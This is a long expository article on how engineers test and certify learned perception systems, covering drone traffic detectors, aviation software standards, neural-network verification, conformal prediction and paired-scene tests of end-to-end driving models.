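Engineers need roughly 100 million ordinary simulations to estimate a probability of 1 in a million to within about 10%. If they could arrange for half of the simulations to fail, with every failure carrying the same weight, they would need only about a hundred. But they don't know in advance which encounters lead to failure. One remedy is the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds, each time shifting the sampling towards the encounters that came closest to failure.

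The weights have to be right, and no amount of simulation will correct them. Suppose gliders make up 2% of the silent traffic in the encounter model. Testers simulate 5,000 encounters with gliders and 5,000 with other aircraft, and the detector misses 400 gliders and five of the others. The weighted miss rate is

0.02 × 400/5,000 + 0.98 × 5/5,000 = 0.0026

or about 1 in 390. Near a gliding club, where gliders might make up 20% of the silent traffic, the same test results give 0.017, or about 1 in 60. A million more simulations would make the first number more precise without making it any more suitable for the gliding club.

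The same method works for real flights. A test team can fly half its encounters below the horizon, where cameras detect aircraft less reliably, and then weight the results by how often the drone will meet aircraft there in normal use. This is often the best use of a small budget, provided that somebody has measured that frequency.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail instead of estimating a failure rate. A learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the intruder's turns or sensor noise. It earns a reward for causing a near collision and loses points for unlikely disturbances, so over many attempts it learns to cause failures with fairly ordinary events. Katz and colleagues list aircraft collision avoidance among its first uses, and researchers have since applied it to automated driving.

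This helps engineers, who get a specific failure to fix, but it is less useful to an authority that wants to know the total risk. If the program finds a failure with a probability of one in a million, there may be 10,000 other routes to failure, each with a probability of one in a billion, which together are ten times as likely. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety, because the failure may lie somewhere the program did not try. Katz and colleagues say that neither method gives a guarantee, because neither covers every scenario.

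Both also rely on someone's idea of what can vary. Gottschalk and colleagues are reluctant to leave pictures that seem harmless out of a test, because fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems have happened in situations that people would not have considered critical.

### What the model leaves out

Importance sampling can make a rare situation common in simulation only if the encounter model includes that situation. If the model has no parachutists, even a billion simulations will include none, and the resulting miss rate will apply only to airspace without parachutists. The bound from the rule of three likewise holds only for encounters like those in the test.

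The gaps change over time. Katz and colleagues describe separate encounter models for gliders, balloons and airships, which the models of conventional aircraft did not represent. There may be too little data to fit a model for new types of aircraft, so engineers have to rely on expert judgement about how those aircraft will fly. A detector with a proven miss rate against today's traffic could miss aircraft much more often once electric air taxis, with their unfamiliar shapes, become common.

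Operators can at least estimate how much the model leaves out by comparing it with real traffic. If 30,000 independently recorded encounters all fit a category in the model, other kinds probably make up less than 1 in 10,000 encounters in that area. A ground radar or human observers could record the encounters.

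## What can be assured about a neural-network detector

Counting missed encounters tests a detector without examining how it works. Authorities also examine how engineers designed and checked ordinary flight software, because testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. They have much less to examine in a neural network, because its behaviour depends on internal numbers, called weights, that a training program sets from examples.

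### Why ordinary software certification fits poorly

DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, grades software by the harm a failure could cause. A failure could be catastrophic at level A, hazardous at level B, major at level C and minor at level D. At level C and above, developers must link the code to written requirements and show that their tests exercise all the code.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* treats drone collision avoidance as level B and describes how engineers translated the requirements into formal logic and had a program search them for contradictions. The program found a scenario in which the system identified a threat and did nothing, because one requirement didn't state when a manoeuvre should begin. After the engineers rewrote that requirement, the program found no such scenario among those with up to five objects of each kind.

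The engineers also defined the range and angles within which the system must watch the sky, and the program confirmed that the modelled system detects all traffic inside that volume. This proves only that the requirements are consistent, because any aircraft that meets the criteria counts as detected in the logical model. The model leaves out the possibility that a camera fails to pick out a grey glider against a hillside.

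In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer identify two problems with applying the method to neural networks. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Test coverage also stops being a useful measure, because every input passes through the whole network, so one picture can produce 100% coverage.

The deeper problem is that an engineer can require a camera to detect any light aircraft at 1.9 kilometres, but can't specify which patterns of pixels are aircraft. Labelled training pictures take the place of that specification, and they contain only a tiny share of the possible views.

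### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends the usual checks on software development to a neural network's data and training, an approach it calls learning assurance. EASA developed the idea in two joint studies with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops camera systems for pilots. EASA called the first study's report a major first step and credited it with the "W-shaped" development cycle, which adds a second V, for data and training, to the V-shaped diagram that engineers use for design and testing. The second study used visual traffic detection as its example. It took ten months and ended in May 2021 with a 136-page report, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021).

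A developer who wants to put an aircraft detector on a delivery drone would start by defining the operational design domain, such as flights over farmland in daylight with at least five nautical miles of visibility. It must cover whatever affects the image, so it should list backgrounds, sun angles and aircraft types as well as places.

The next step is to set requirements for the data. The pictures must cover the domain and be labelled correctly. Four backgrounds, three sun positions, five types of aircraft and eight directions of approach make 480 combinations, so 100 encounters for each would total 48,000. Dividing visibility into three bands would triple that. A developer can check such a grid for gaps, but only for the factors someone thought to include.

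The third step is training, which the developer has to document well enough to trace how each version of the network was produced. EASA's guidance focuses on supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples, and the training must finish before the network enters service.

The developer then verifies the trained network on separate data that reflect real operations, and checks that small disturbances, such as image noise, don't change the result much. After engineers convert the network to run on the drone's small computer, they must show that the conversion hasn't made it worse, since rounding the weights could lower a faint aircraft's score below the detection threshold.

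The developer must also argue that the network will do about as well on new pictures as on those it has already processed. EASA asks for a quantified bound on the difference. Learning theory offers several, and one of the simplest is

difference ≤ √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here N is the number of different networks that training could have produced, n is the number of independent pictures, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a small network with a million 32-bit weights, ln N is about 22 million. To keep the difference below one percentage point with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 110 billion training pictures.

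If the developer instead tests the network on pictures that were not used to train or choose it, N is 1 and about 15,000 pictures are enough. More refined theories narrow the gap, but the argument still depends mainly on the separate test set. A margin of one percentage point is also far too coarse to show a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and the earlier limits on sample size still apply. Both calculations assume that the pictures come from the same mix of conditions as future flights.

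The European Union funded a project on these weak points, called MLEAP, through its Horizon Europe programme, and EASA managed it. EASA says the two-year project looked for practical ways to show that data are representative and that a network generalises. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the work.

The US regulator, the FAA, has a different emphasis. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it worries about standards that focus on the development process instead of the finished product. It wants measurements of the deployed network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This concern is reasonable for a detector, because a well-documented process can still produce a network that misses gliders. But tests of the finished network can have the same gaps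 as the training data, and an auditor may find those gaps only by examining how the developer collected the data.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance for applicants | Published June 2026, comments closed in August |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | General rules on trustworthy AI | Proposed November 2025, comments closed in March 2026 |
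| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Joint standard for machine learning in aviation | Draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Safety of car functions that work as designed but perform inadequately | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Guidance on AI safety in road vehicles | Published December 2024 |

EASA has no binding rules for learned detectors yet. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of September 2026 EASA had not responded to comments on its general proposal, and a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. The general proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A drone that avoids traffic without human help is closer to what EASA (2026) calls level 3, advanced automation, which so far appears only in the new concept paper.

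The joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target of June 2026. By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed the end of December instead, with the supporting information and worked use cases due in mid-2027.

The first edition will stop at level C, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for levels A and B. EASA likewise won't initially accept machine learning at those levels. That would rule out a learned detector in the level B drone system described above, unless the designers could show that the detector itself belonged at a lower level. Putting the detector inside a larger system doesn't by itself lower its level. Small drones may face a much less demanding level, since ASTM's standard for them allows dangerously misleading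 information up to once per 1,000 flight hours in low-risk airspace.

The standard can help a regulator judge a detector only if someone sets suitable performance thresholds. SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed network as software that is either correct or incorrect, but they also equate its safety with meeting agreed thresholds. A detector can therefore count as "correct" while missing 2% of aircraft, if the threshold allows it.

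Early applications have been modest. The FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on a way to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore. Daedalean's traffic detectors for aeroplanes and helicopters are closer to a lookout. AIN's *Situational Intelligence* (2025) reported that Daedalean was aiming for level C, and that the detectors had been through two of four audits and should be certified by the end of 2025. When Destinus, an aerospace and defence company, finished buying Daedalean in January 2026, Aerospace Testing International reported that civil work would continue alongside more military work, but mentioned no approval for either detector.

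According to AOPA, Daedalean's aeroplane product, PilotEye, adds to existing traffic systems. A pilot can still look out of the window, so if PilotEye misses a glider, the pilot is in much the same position as without it, unless having it has led them to look out less. A drone that relies on the same detector alone has no such backup, so approval for PilotEye would not be enough to justify approving the drone.

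Under ISO 21448, car makers should identify conditions in which a system that hasn't malfunctioned could still cause harm, reduce the risk in those they know about, and search for those they don't. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on data, training and the safety argument for AI components. It doesn't set a miss rate that every pedestrian detector must meet, so each car maker has to derive and justify its own.

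### Proving something about every input

Neural-network verification proves a property for every input in a defined set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tried. Suppose one unit in a network computes 2a − b and replaces any negative result with zero. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, the output must lie between 1 and 4. Verification programs carry such bounds through the whole network. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the programs split the problem into cases.

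The best-known early test used ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger drones. Its table of manoeuvres took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in less than three megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the intruder and the two aircraft's speeds, and 300 units that switch between zero and a positive output. The units can be set in about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the program ruled out most of these without examining each one.

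The verification program proved several properties of the network and also found violations. For example, when the intruder was far above or below the drone and the previous advice was a gentle left turn, the network should have either repeated that advice or reported no conflict. The program found an input for which the network did neither. Ordinary testing could easily have missed that input.

A successful proof guarantees that the network has the stated property for every input in the chosen set. It assumes those inputs describe the real encounter correctly. If a camera system misclassifies the intruder as a bird, the network never receives the intruder's distance and the proof doesn't apply. A proof in exact arithmetic may also not hold in the rounded arithmetic of an onboard computer, which is one reason EASA wants evidence about the network's conversion for onboard use.

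Networks that take images are much harder to verify. The detector that Kapoor and colleagues fly takes two frames of about 1.25 million pixels each, compared with five inputs for an ACAS Xu network. Nobody can define the set of all pictures that contain an aircraft, either, so researchers usually take one picture and prove that the detector's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than, say, 1%. This shows that the detector resists slight noise in that picture. The proof does not cover an aircraft turning by ten degrees, because that changes some pixels by far more than 1%.

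### Replacing the camera with a generator

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, worked around the missing set of pictures. They studied an aircraft that uses a wing-mounted camera to taxi along the centreline of a runway. Its state consists of its distance from the centreline and its angle to it. They trained a second network, the generator, to draw the picture that the camera would take in any given state. The generator also had two inputs that represented other variation between pictures.

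Joining the generator to the controller produced a network with only four inputs, two of which describe the aircraft's state. The researchers divided the possible states into small cells and calculated where the aircraft could go next from each cell, whatever the values of the other two inputs. By repeating this calculation, they showed that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and steer it towards the centre.

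The pictures were only 8 by 16 pixels. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, analysed several control steps together to reduce the error that builds up from step to step. For the taxiing aircraft, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. They also studied an emergency braking system whose pictures had 24 times as many values. Their method could prove some starting states safe, where the older method could prove none. Those pictures were still roughly 400 times smaller than one frame from the aircraft detector.

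This method guarantees that the whole control loop, from image to movement, behaves safely, which matters more than labelling one image correctly. But the guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. The original study measured how well these covered the images the generator was meant to imitate. Those came from a flight simulator, so the proof is two steps removed from a real runway. It does not cover sunlight reflecting off a wet surface, for example, if the simulator never rendered it.

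A runway with a painted line is also a favourable case. An aircraft in the sky may occupy a few pixels in front of any landscape or cloud, and if a generator omits one kind of background, verification could miss the failures an authority is looking for.

### Contracts between perception and control

A perception contract sets a limit on the perception system's error. Engineers prove, without analysing pictures, that the vehicle stays safe as long as the error remains within that limit. They then test separately whether the perception system stays within it.

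Kapoor and colleagues' drone shows why such a limit is useful. Its controller uses a control barrier function, a formula that restricts how fast the drone may approach another aircraft as the gap shrinks. A simplified version might require

closing speed ≤ 0.1 × (distance − 200 metres)

If the aircraft are closing at 40 metres per second, the fastest speed in the team's flight tests, the controller must act when they are 600 metres apart. If the camera overestimates distance by 20%, it reads 600 metres when the true distance is 500, so the controller acts too late to satisfy the rule.

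A contract could state that the reading never exceeds the true distance by more than 20%. The controller would then divide every reading by 1.2, so it would act at a reading of 720 metres. Tolerating this error means that the drone turns three seconds earlier than it needs to when the camera is exactly right. A better camera would reduce that time.

To derive their guarantee, Kapoor and colleagues assume that the intruder flies straight at constant speed and doesn't react to the drone, and they ignore height. Most importantly, the barrier works only while the camera has a track, so it can't keep the drone away from an aircraft the camera hasn't found. The team used measurements of the detector to work out the ranges at which it was reliable, and flew about 80 hours of tests at two sites. These results support the design, but if the detector meets its contract in 95% of encounters, the proof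 doesn't cover the other 5%.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied the idea to an aircraft landing by camera, described by 6 variables, and a drone flying through gates, described by 12. Their program searched for the conditions in which perception was accurate enough for a safe landing, and found that a low sun could break the contract. An operator can therefore forbid landings towards a low sun. The proof about the controller is mathematical, but the claim that the camera meets the contract still rests on samples.

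### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a limit that future errors will rarely exceed. A tester records the detector's error in n calibration encounters and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To cover the next encounter with probability 1 − α, the tester takes the error in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a target of 90%, the error bound is the 90th smallest distance error from 99 calibration encounters. If that error is 240 metres, the distance error in the next encounter will be at most 240 metres with a probability of at least 90%. This result holds for any detector, however opaque, and doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed. However, the next encounter must be exchangeable with the calibration encounters, meaning that any of the 100 could equally well have come last.

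In the Canadian helicopter trials, the camera missed the intruder in 22 of 77 intercepts. If a miss counts as an infinite error, a 90% limit would be the 71st smallest of the 77 errors, but only 55 are finite. The best guarantee with a finite limit is therefore about 70%. A limit calculated without the misses would look reassuring but would apply only to aircraft the camera had already found.

If the tester had calibrated only on the 59 intercepts above the horizon, where the camera missed no more than four, the 90% limit would have been finite and seemed acceptable. It would have failed in all 18 intercepts below the horizon, where the camera found nothing. The calculation would have been correct, but the intercepts below the horizon would not have been exchangeable with those above it.

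Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average and, like an average miss rate, can hide poor results in haze. A developer with enough hazy flights can calibrate separately for haze.

A moving vehicle adds another difficulty, because its own decisions affect what it sees next. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Perceive with Confidence* by treating each whole room as one calibration sample and enlarging the detected obstacles enough to cover the errors from any position in the room. In tests in unfamiliar rooms, their four-legged robot avoided obstacles more reliably than with the alternatives they tried. The guarantee holds only for new rooms that resemble the calibration rooms, so the method could still fail in a room full of glass tables.

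### When conditions change

All of these methods depend on the evidence matching the conditions in service to some degree. Engineers call a mismatch distribution shift, and weather is its most familiar cause. In 2021 the American Automobile Association tested cars with automatic emergency braking while spraying water over their windscreens. At 35 miles per hour, a third of the runs ended in a collision with a stationary car. Dirt and insects on the windscreen had little effect, so a person could easily have guessed wrong about which conditions would matter.

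A pedestrian's clothing can affect whether a car slows down for them. In January 2025 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported tests of three cars driving at night towards a pedestrian dummy. Two of them hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, and reflective strips like those road workers wear made those two cars less likely to slow down. The third avoided the dummy in all but one run. The tests didn't show whether the sensors, the detectors or later software failed. But a maker that tested only with dummies in dark clothes, expecting them to be the hardest to see, would have missed the effect of the strips.

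Deliberate interference is different because someone is looking for the detector's weak points. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested known attacks on cars already on sale. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but overall they succeeded much less often than earlier laboratory results suggested. One likely reason is that many cars keep a recognised sign in memory, so an attacker has to hide it continuously. The same may apply to aircraft detectors that keep a track through missed frames, but this would need to be tested.

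Testers can't use ordinary encounters to estimate the risk of deliberate interference, because the attacker chooses the conditions. The first edition of ED-324 leaves out information security, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report. A detector could therefore meet the standard without any evidence that it resists a determined attacker.

Restricting the domain reduces distribution shift but can't eliminate it, because new paint schemes, crops and kinds of aircraft appear after the developer has collected the data. A monitor that flags unfamiliar input could help, provided it doesn't fail on the same inputs as the detector.

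### Is the missing specification fatal?

Sceptics argue that a detector can't be certified without a complete specification, because certification compares a product with its specification. They say nobody can show that the tests covered what "aircraft" means. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee accepted part of this argument. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* was written to explain why existing standards can't reliably be used for AI.

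Supporters reply that authorities should judge a function by what it does. Ford, a speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, argues that engineers should verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network.

The supporters are right that the problem is older than neural networks. Engineers could write an aircraft detector by hand, trace every line to a requirement and still have no proof that it recognised aircraft. Tracing would show that the program followed its rules, but those rules might not describe every glider. Engineers specify radar without a complete definition of an aircraft, using the probability of detecting a target of a given size at a given distance. They can set the same kind of requirement for a learned detector.

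A radar that detects a small reflector will generally detect a larger one, so a small reflector can serve as the hardest test case. A camera has no equivalent, so the developer has to collect evidence across the whole domain and cannot be sure that the data cover every way an aircraft might look.

That uncertainty is tolerable when the domain is narrow, the permitted miss rate is fairly high and something else can catch a miss. A traffic detector that assists a pilot in clear weather meets these conditions, and so may one on a small drone over farmland if the authority accepts ASTM's limits. The uncertainty is much harder to justify for a large drone that relies on one camera to avoid silent traffic, because the permitted failure rate is too low to demonstrate by sampling and none of the formal methods can yet supply the missing evidence about real images.

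## Testing agents whose perception cannot be read out

A tester can check a learned detector by comparing the objects it outputs with those actually present. An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in camera images, and usually the car's own recent speed, and produces a planned path or steering and braking commands. It need not output the objects it detects. When a pedestrian steps into view, many of the network's internal numbers, called activations, change, but none is labeled "pedestrian". A tester can see that the car slowed, but not whether the pedestrian was the reason.

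### Two kinds of opacity

A tester may be unable to read an agent's perception because the agent has no readable representation of its surroundings, or because its maker won't allow access. The chip company NVIDIA has released the weights of a driving model called Alpamayo-1.5, so anyone can record its activations, but they won't find a list of objects there. A conventional self-driving car may keep a readable list that its maker treats as a trade secret. A regulator can demand access to the model, but this helps only when the obstacle is secrecy.

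What a tester can learn depends on their level of access. A tester with one level in this table usually also has the levels above it.

| What the tester can do | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Put objects in front of the finished vehicle and watch it | Track tests, one run at a time |
| Feed in chosen sensor data and read the planned path | Thousands of edited or simulated scenes |
| Read object displays, logs or written explanations | Comparing these outputs with the truth and with the path |
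| Read and change the activations | Finding out what information the network holds and whether it affects the path |
| Retrain the network | Finding out whether a failure comes from the training data |

### Two cars at a crossing

Two cars approach a marked crossing at 50 kilometres per hour while a woman waits to step out. Both slow down and let her cross. Car A slows because it has detected her. Car B slows at every marked crossing, because the human drivers in its training data usually did, and it would have slowed in the same way if no one had been there. A tester who repeats the run 100 times will pass both cars every time. On the next street, a man crosses where there is no marked crossing, and only car A stops for him.

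An agent's behaviour does not by itself establish what it perceived, because any finite set of test results fits several explanations. A car that yields at a crossing might be responding to the pedestrian, her shadow, the stripes on the road or the brake lights of the car ahead. More runs at the same crossing will not show which cue it used if all of them are present every time.

An engineer might reply that only behaviour matters, because the car's duty is to yield and a pedestrian who crosses safely has no reason to care what happened inside the network. On this view, some test can reveal any difference between the two cars that would hurt someone.

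This reply is right about what a test should measure, and under it the tester doesn't need a theory of what it means for a machine to see. But it works only if the tests distinguish the two cars, which requires someone to think of testing them on an unmarked street. Certifying a car also means predicting how it will behave in places nobody tested. Car A's record at marked crossings is some evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, while car B's is almost none, and the tester can't tell from the record alone which car they have.

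### Driving with the cameras off

Car B has real counterparts. Researchers often score end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by measuring how far the planned path lies from the one the human driver took. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received no camera images, only the car's speed, acceleration, turning rate and a driving command such as "turn left". Its average error over the next three seconds was 0.35 metres. VAD and UniAD, two leading planners that used cameras as well as the car's own motion, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres.

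A planner could easily pass the test without perceiving its surroundings, because the car was driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. A planner that keeps roughly the same speed and turning rate will usually end up close to the human driver's path.

Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its object detection score fell to zero, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images alone and halved VAD's speed input, the error rose to 3.19 metres.

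The paper describes VAD's planning as largely unaffected by the blank images, which is fair for the average error but less so for safety. VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and the rate at which its paths crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. The cameras did contribute something, but little of it showed in the average error, which is the usual score.

### Paired scenes

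A tester can tell car A from car B by running the same scene with and without the pedestrian. Aviation engineers simulate each encounter with and without the avoidance system, whereas this test keeps the system on and removes the pedestrian.

The tester first chooses scenes in which the car must clearly yield to a pedestrian, and decides in advance what will count as yielding, such as a path that stops short of the crossing. The crossing should be in open view, because a careful driver also slows for one hidden behind a parked van. The tester then copies each scene without the pedestrian, keeping everything else the same, including the light, the other traffic and the car's recent speed.

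In a recorded drive, the human driver may already have been braking for the pedestrian. A network that receives the falling speed as an input can continue slowing without using the cameras, so the tester should begin the scene before the human reacted or set the speed independently.

Suppose a tester runs 200 pairs on each car. The counts in this table are invented.

| Result of the pair | Car A | Car B |
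|---|---|---|
| Yields only when the pedestrian is there | 172 | 8 |
| Yields in both versions | 8 | 172 |
| Yields only when the pedestrian is absent | 2 | 4 |
| Yields in neither version | 18 | 16 |

Each car yields in 180 of the 200 scenes with a pedestrian, so an ordinary test doesn't distinguish them. When the pedestrian is removed from the same scenes, car A yields in 10 and car B in 176. Her presence raises the yielding rate by 85 percentage points for car A and by two for car B. Car B behaved differently between the two versions of only 12 scenes, yielding only with the pedestrian in eight and only without her in four. A fair coin tossed 12 times gives at least eight heads about 19% of the time, so this is very little evidence that the pedestrian affects car B at all.

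Car A still failed to yield in 20 scenes, so it responds to pedestrians but not reliably. The pairs also don't show which feature of the pedestrian it responds to. To help find out, the tester could make control pairs by replacing the pedestrian with a litter bin of the same height, or by editing a patch of empty pavement. A car that yields to edited pavement is responding to traces of the editing.

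On a test track, a tester can run a pair of trials, one with a dummy and one without, and needs no access to the software. A drone can fly the same leg with and without an intruder. Editing images allows far more pairs, but the tester has to check the edits. *SparseWAM* (2026) used an image generator to add pedestrians to open roads and remove vehicles from in front of the car, with 400 pairs of each kind. It warns that such edits can fail silently, for example by leaving part of a vehicle visible or changing the road layout.

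Yang, Huang and colleagues (*Beyond the Leaderboard*, 2026) applied the method to six released driving models, using only their inputs and planned paths. They erased a pedestrian from real photographs and checked the edits with a separate detector, which found the pedestrian in every original but only 8.5% of the edited images. Pasting similar patches onto empty road moved the planned paths 5 to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, so traces left by editing explain only a small part of the effect.

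The models rarely avoided pedestrians. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where that person would be. Yang and colleagues counted a response as avoidance if putting the pedestrian back in view shifted the path and increased its clearance by at least half a metre each. The models did this in 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%).

This figure has limitations. The recorded car was standing still in most of these scenes, so the researchers gave the models speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second, which did not match the images. However, the avoidance rate was the same at the recorded speeds, with only one case in 53. The plans also covered just 2.5 seconds, and a real car would plan again as it got closer. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how much the pedestrian's presence improved the safety of the path, the best model scored 0.10 and the recorded human drivers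 scored 0.57, so a competent driver can do fairly well on the test.

The study also found a version of car B in DiffusionDrive, a model that planned to travel only half as far as the human driver did. Paths this short rarely reach a pedestrian, so a model that plans them can get a good safety score without yielding to anyone.

### Finding a threshold from behaviour

Once a tester has established that a car responds to a pedestrian, they can make the pedestrian harder to detect until the car stops responding. Vision scientists use the same approach with infants and animals because they can't report what they see. This lets the tester measure a detection threshold without access to the car's neural network.

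The tester changes one property at a time, such as distance, the contrast between her clothes and the background, or how much of her a parked car hides. At each level, the tester runs several pairs and corrects for the times the car would have yielded anyway:

corrected rate = (rate with pedestrian − rate without) / (1 − rate without)

If the car yields in 60% of runs with a faintly visible pedestrian and in 20% of runs without one, the corrected rate is 50%. Scientists often define the threshold as the level at which this rate passes 50%. A safety requirement would have to use something like 99%, which takes many more runs. By the rule of three, showing that a car fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure. To save time, the tester can lower the contrast after each success and raise it after each failure, so that most runs are close to the threshold.

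Tests that vary the pedestrian's distance are the hardest to interpret. At 50 kilometres per hour, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 32 metres, so a car that starts to slow 35 metres away may have detected the pedestrian at 100 metres and not needed to brake sooner. Tests that vary contrast or occlusion avoid this problem if the pedestrian stands at a distance where the car must already brake. If the car then brakes for her in a white coat but not in a grey one, the difference can be attributed to her visibility, because the required manoeuvre is the same in both cases.

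Testers also have to compare a threshold with the distance the car needs to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) did this for ordinary detectors, whose outputs can be read directly. In one run at 25 miles per hour, the car needed 19 metres to stop, and the detectors failed on a stop sign partly hidden by a person. For an end-to-end car, the tester would look for the same failure in how the car brakes.

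The behavioural threshold is a minimum estimate of what the car perceives, since the network may detect a pedestrian without the car acting on it. This possibility hardly matters for the duty to yield, but it matters a great deal to someone repairing the car.

### Information that is present but unused

A tester who can read a network's activations can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict something such as whether a pedestrian is in the road. The tester records activations in scenes with and without pedestrians, trains the probe on some of them, and tests it on activations from places not in the training data. If the probe succeeds, the information is somewhere in the network, but the network may not use it to drive.

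Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo-1.5 on pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. Given one scene with the obstacle and one without, their probe would pick out the one with the obstacle 99.8% of the time. Yet 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle, and every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away produced such paths.

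At such short range, some of those stops may have been physically impossible, so the longer tests are stronger evidence. In these, the model replanned repeatedly as it approached a stationary car, which the researchers had placed 40 metres ahead in 24 reconstructions of real roads. The model drove 18 of the 24 without a collision when the road was clear, and adding the car caused a collision in 13 of those 18. Braking at no more than 1.4 metres per second squared would have been enough, which is less than a fifth of the braking assumed by the driver model in UN Regulation 157.

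An inserted car might look unnatural, so they also took scenes that already contained a car ahead and made that car stop. In 24 of these scenes, the model had to brake to avoid a collision. The model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the run in which the other car drove on, but still hit the car in 13 of the 24.

A failure like this has three possible explanations: the network may hold no information about the obstacle, it may be unable to plan a stop, or the information may have too little influence on the plan. The probe ruled out the first. To check the second, Cercola and colleagues pushed the path generator away from the obstacle's exact position without changing the model's weights, and the 13 collisions fell to none. In another set of simulated scenes, they replaced the exact position with one estimated from the model's own activations. The share of paths that hit the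 obstacle fell from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% when they used the exact position. The network therefore held information good enough to prevent most of these collisions, but that information had too little influence on the plan.

On 120 recordings of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense crowds, removing the car's speed history changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras. Li and colleagues' finding about the planners of 2023 therefore still held for at least one well-known model in 2026. The results come only from that model, though, and much of the evidence is simulated. The model also collided in about a quarter of the reconstructions before anyone added an obstacle, which suggests that the reconstructions themselves caused some difficulty.

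To show that a network uses information, a tester has to change that information inside the network and watch how the car drives. Adding the "pedestrian" pattern to the activations should make the car brake on an empty road, and erasing the pattern should keep the car from braking for a real pedestrian. A random change of the same size should have neither effect.

Early attempts to change driving behavior by altering a model's internal features have given weak results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) identified features that reacted when an edit added a pedestrian or a stop sign, or turned a green light red. Amplifying a feature changed braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.172. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated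 Driving* (2026) had more success in changing what models wrote about an image, but this does not show that a vehicle's path would also change.

Another option is to replace the separate classifier with the model's own planner. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) passes the representation at each of 33 stages in a network straight to the planner to see how good a plan it can make. This comes closer to measuring the information the planner can use, because a powerful probe can extract patterns that the planner can't. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines probes with interventions and finds that models often give too little weight to the dangerous vehicle until late in a near-collision. Correcting the models' internal predictions tended to make their plans safer.

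### When the model also lists objects

Many end-to-end models have an extra output that draws boxes around objects or marks occupied space. Developers add it because it helps training, and it can also drive a display for passengers. A tester can compare this output with ground truth in the usual way.

The planner may not take the list of detected objects as input. If it doesn't, the display could show every pedestrian while the car drives as if the road were empty. Nearly the reverse happened with VAD when its cameras were blank. Its object detection failed completely, but its average path hardly changed.

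If the planner reads the list, the tester can delete a pedestrian from it and check whether the car stops yielding. If the planner doesn't read the list, the tester can compare failures across many encounters. Suppose a car fails to yield in half the scenes where the display omits the pedestrian and in 1% of the rest. The display and the driving then probably share a cause of failure, and a pedestrian missing from the display is a useful warning sign. If the car fails equally often in both groups, the display is weak evidence about the driving.

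A designer could make the perception testable again by forcing the planner to rely on the list alone. But the planner would then lose anything the list leaves out, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder, and end-to-end designs are meant partly to avoid that loss.

### Explanations that may explain nothing

Vision-language-action models, including Alpamayo-1.5, write a short explanation before they plan a path, for example that the car will slow for a pedestrian in the crossing. Even a correct explanation may not be a readout of what the network perceived, because the network could have produced a sentence that is usually correct without using the image.

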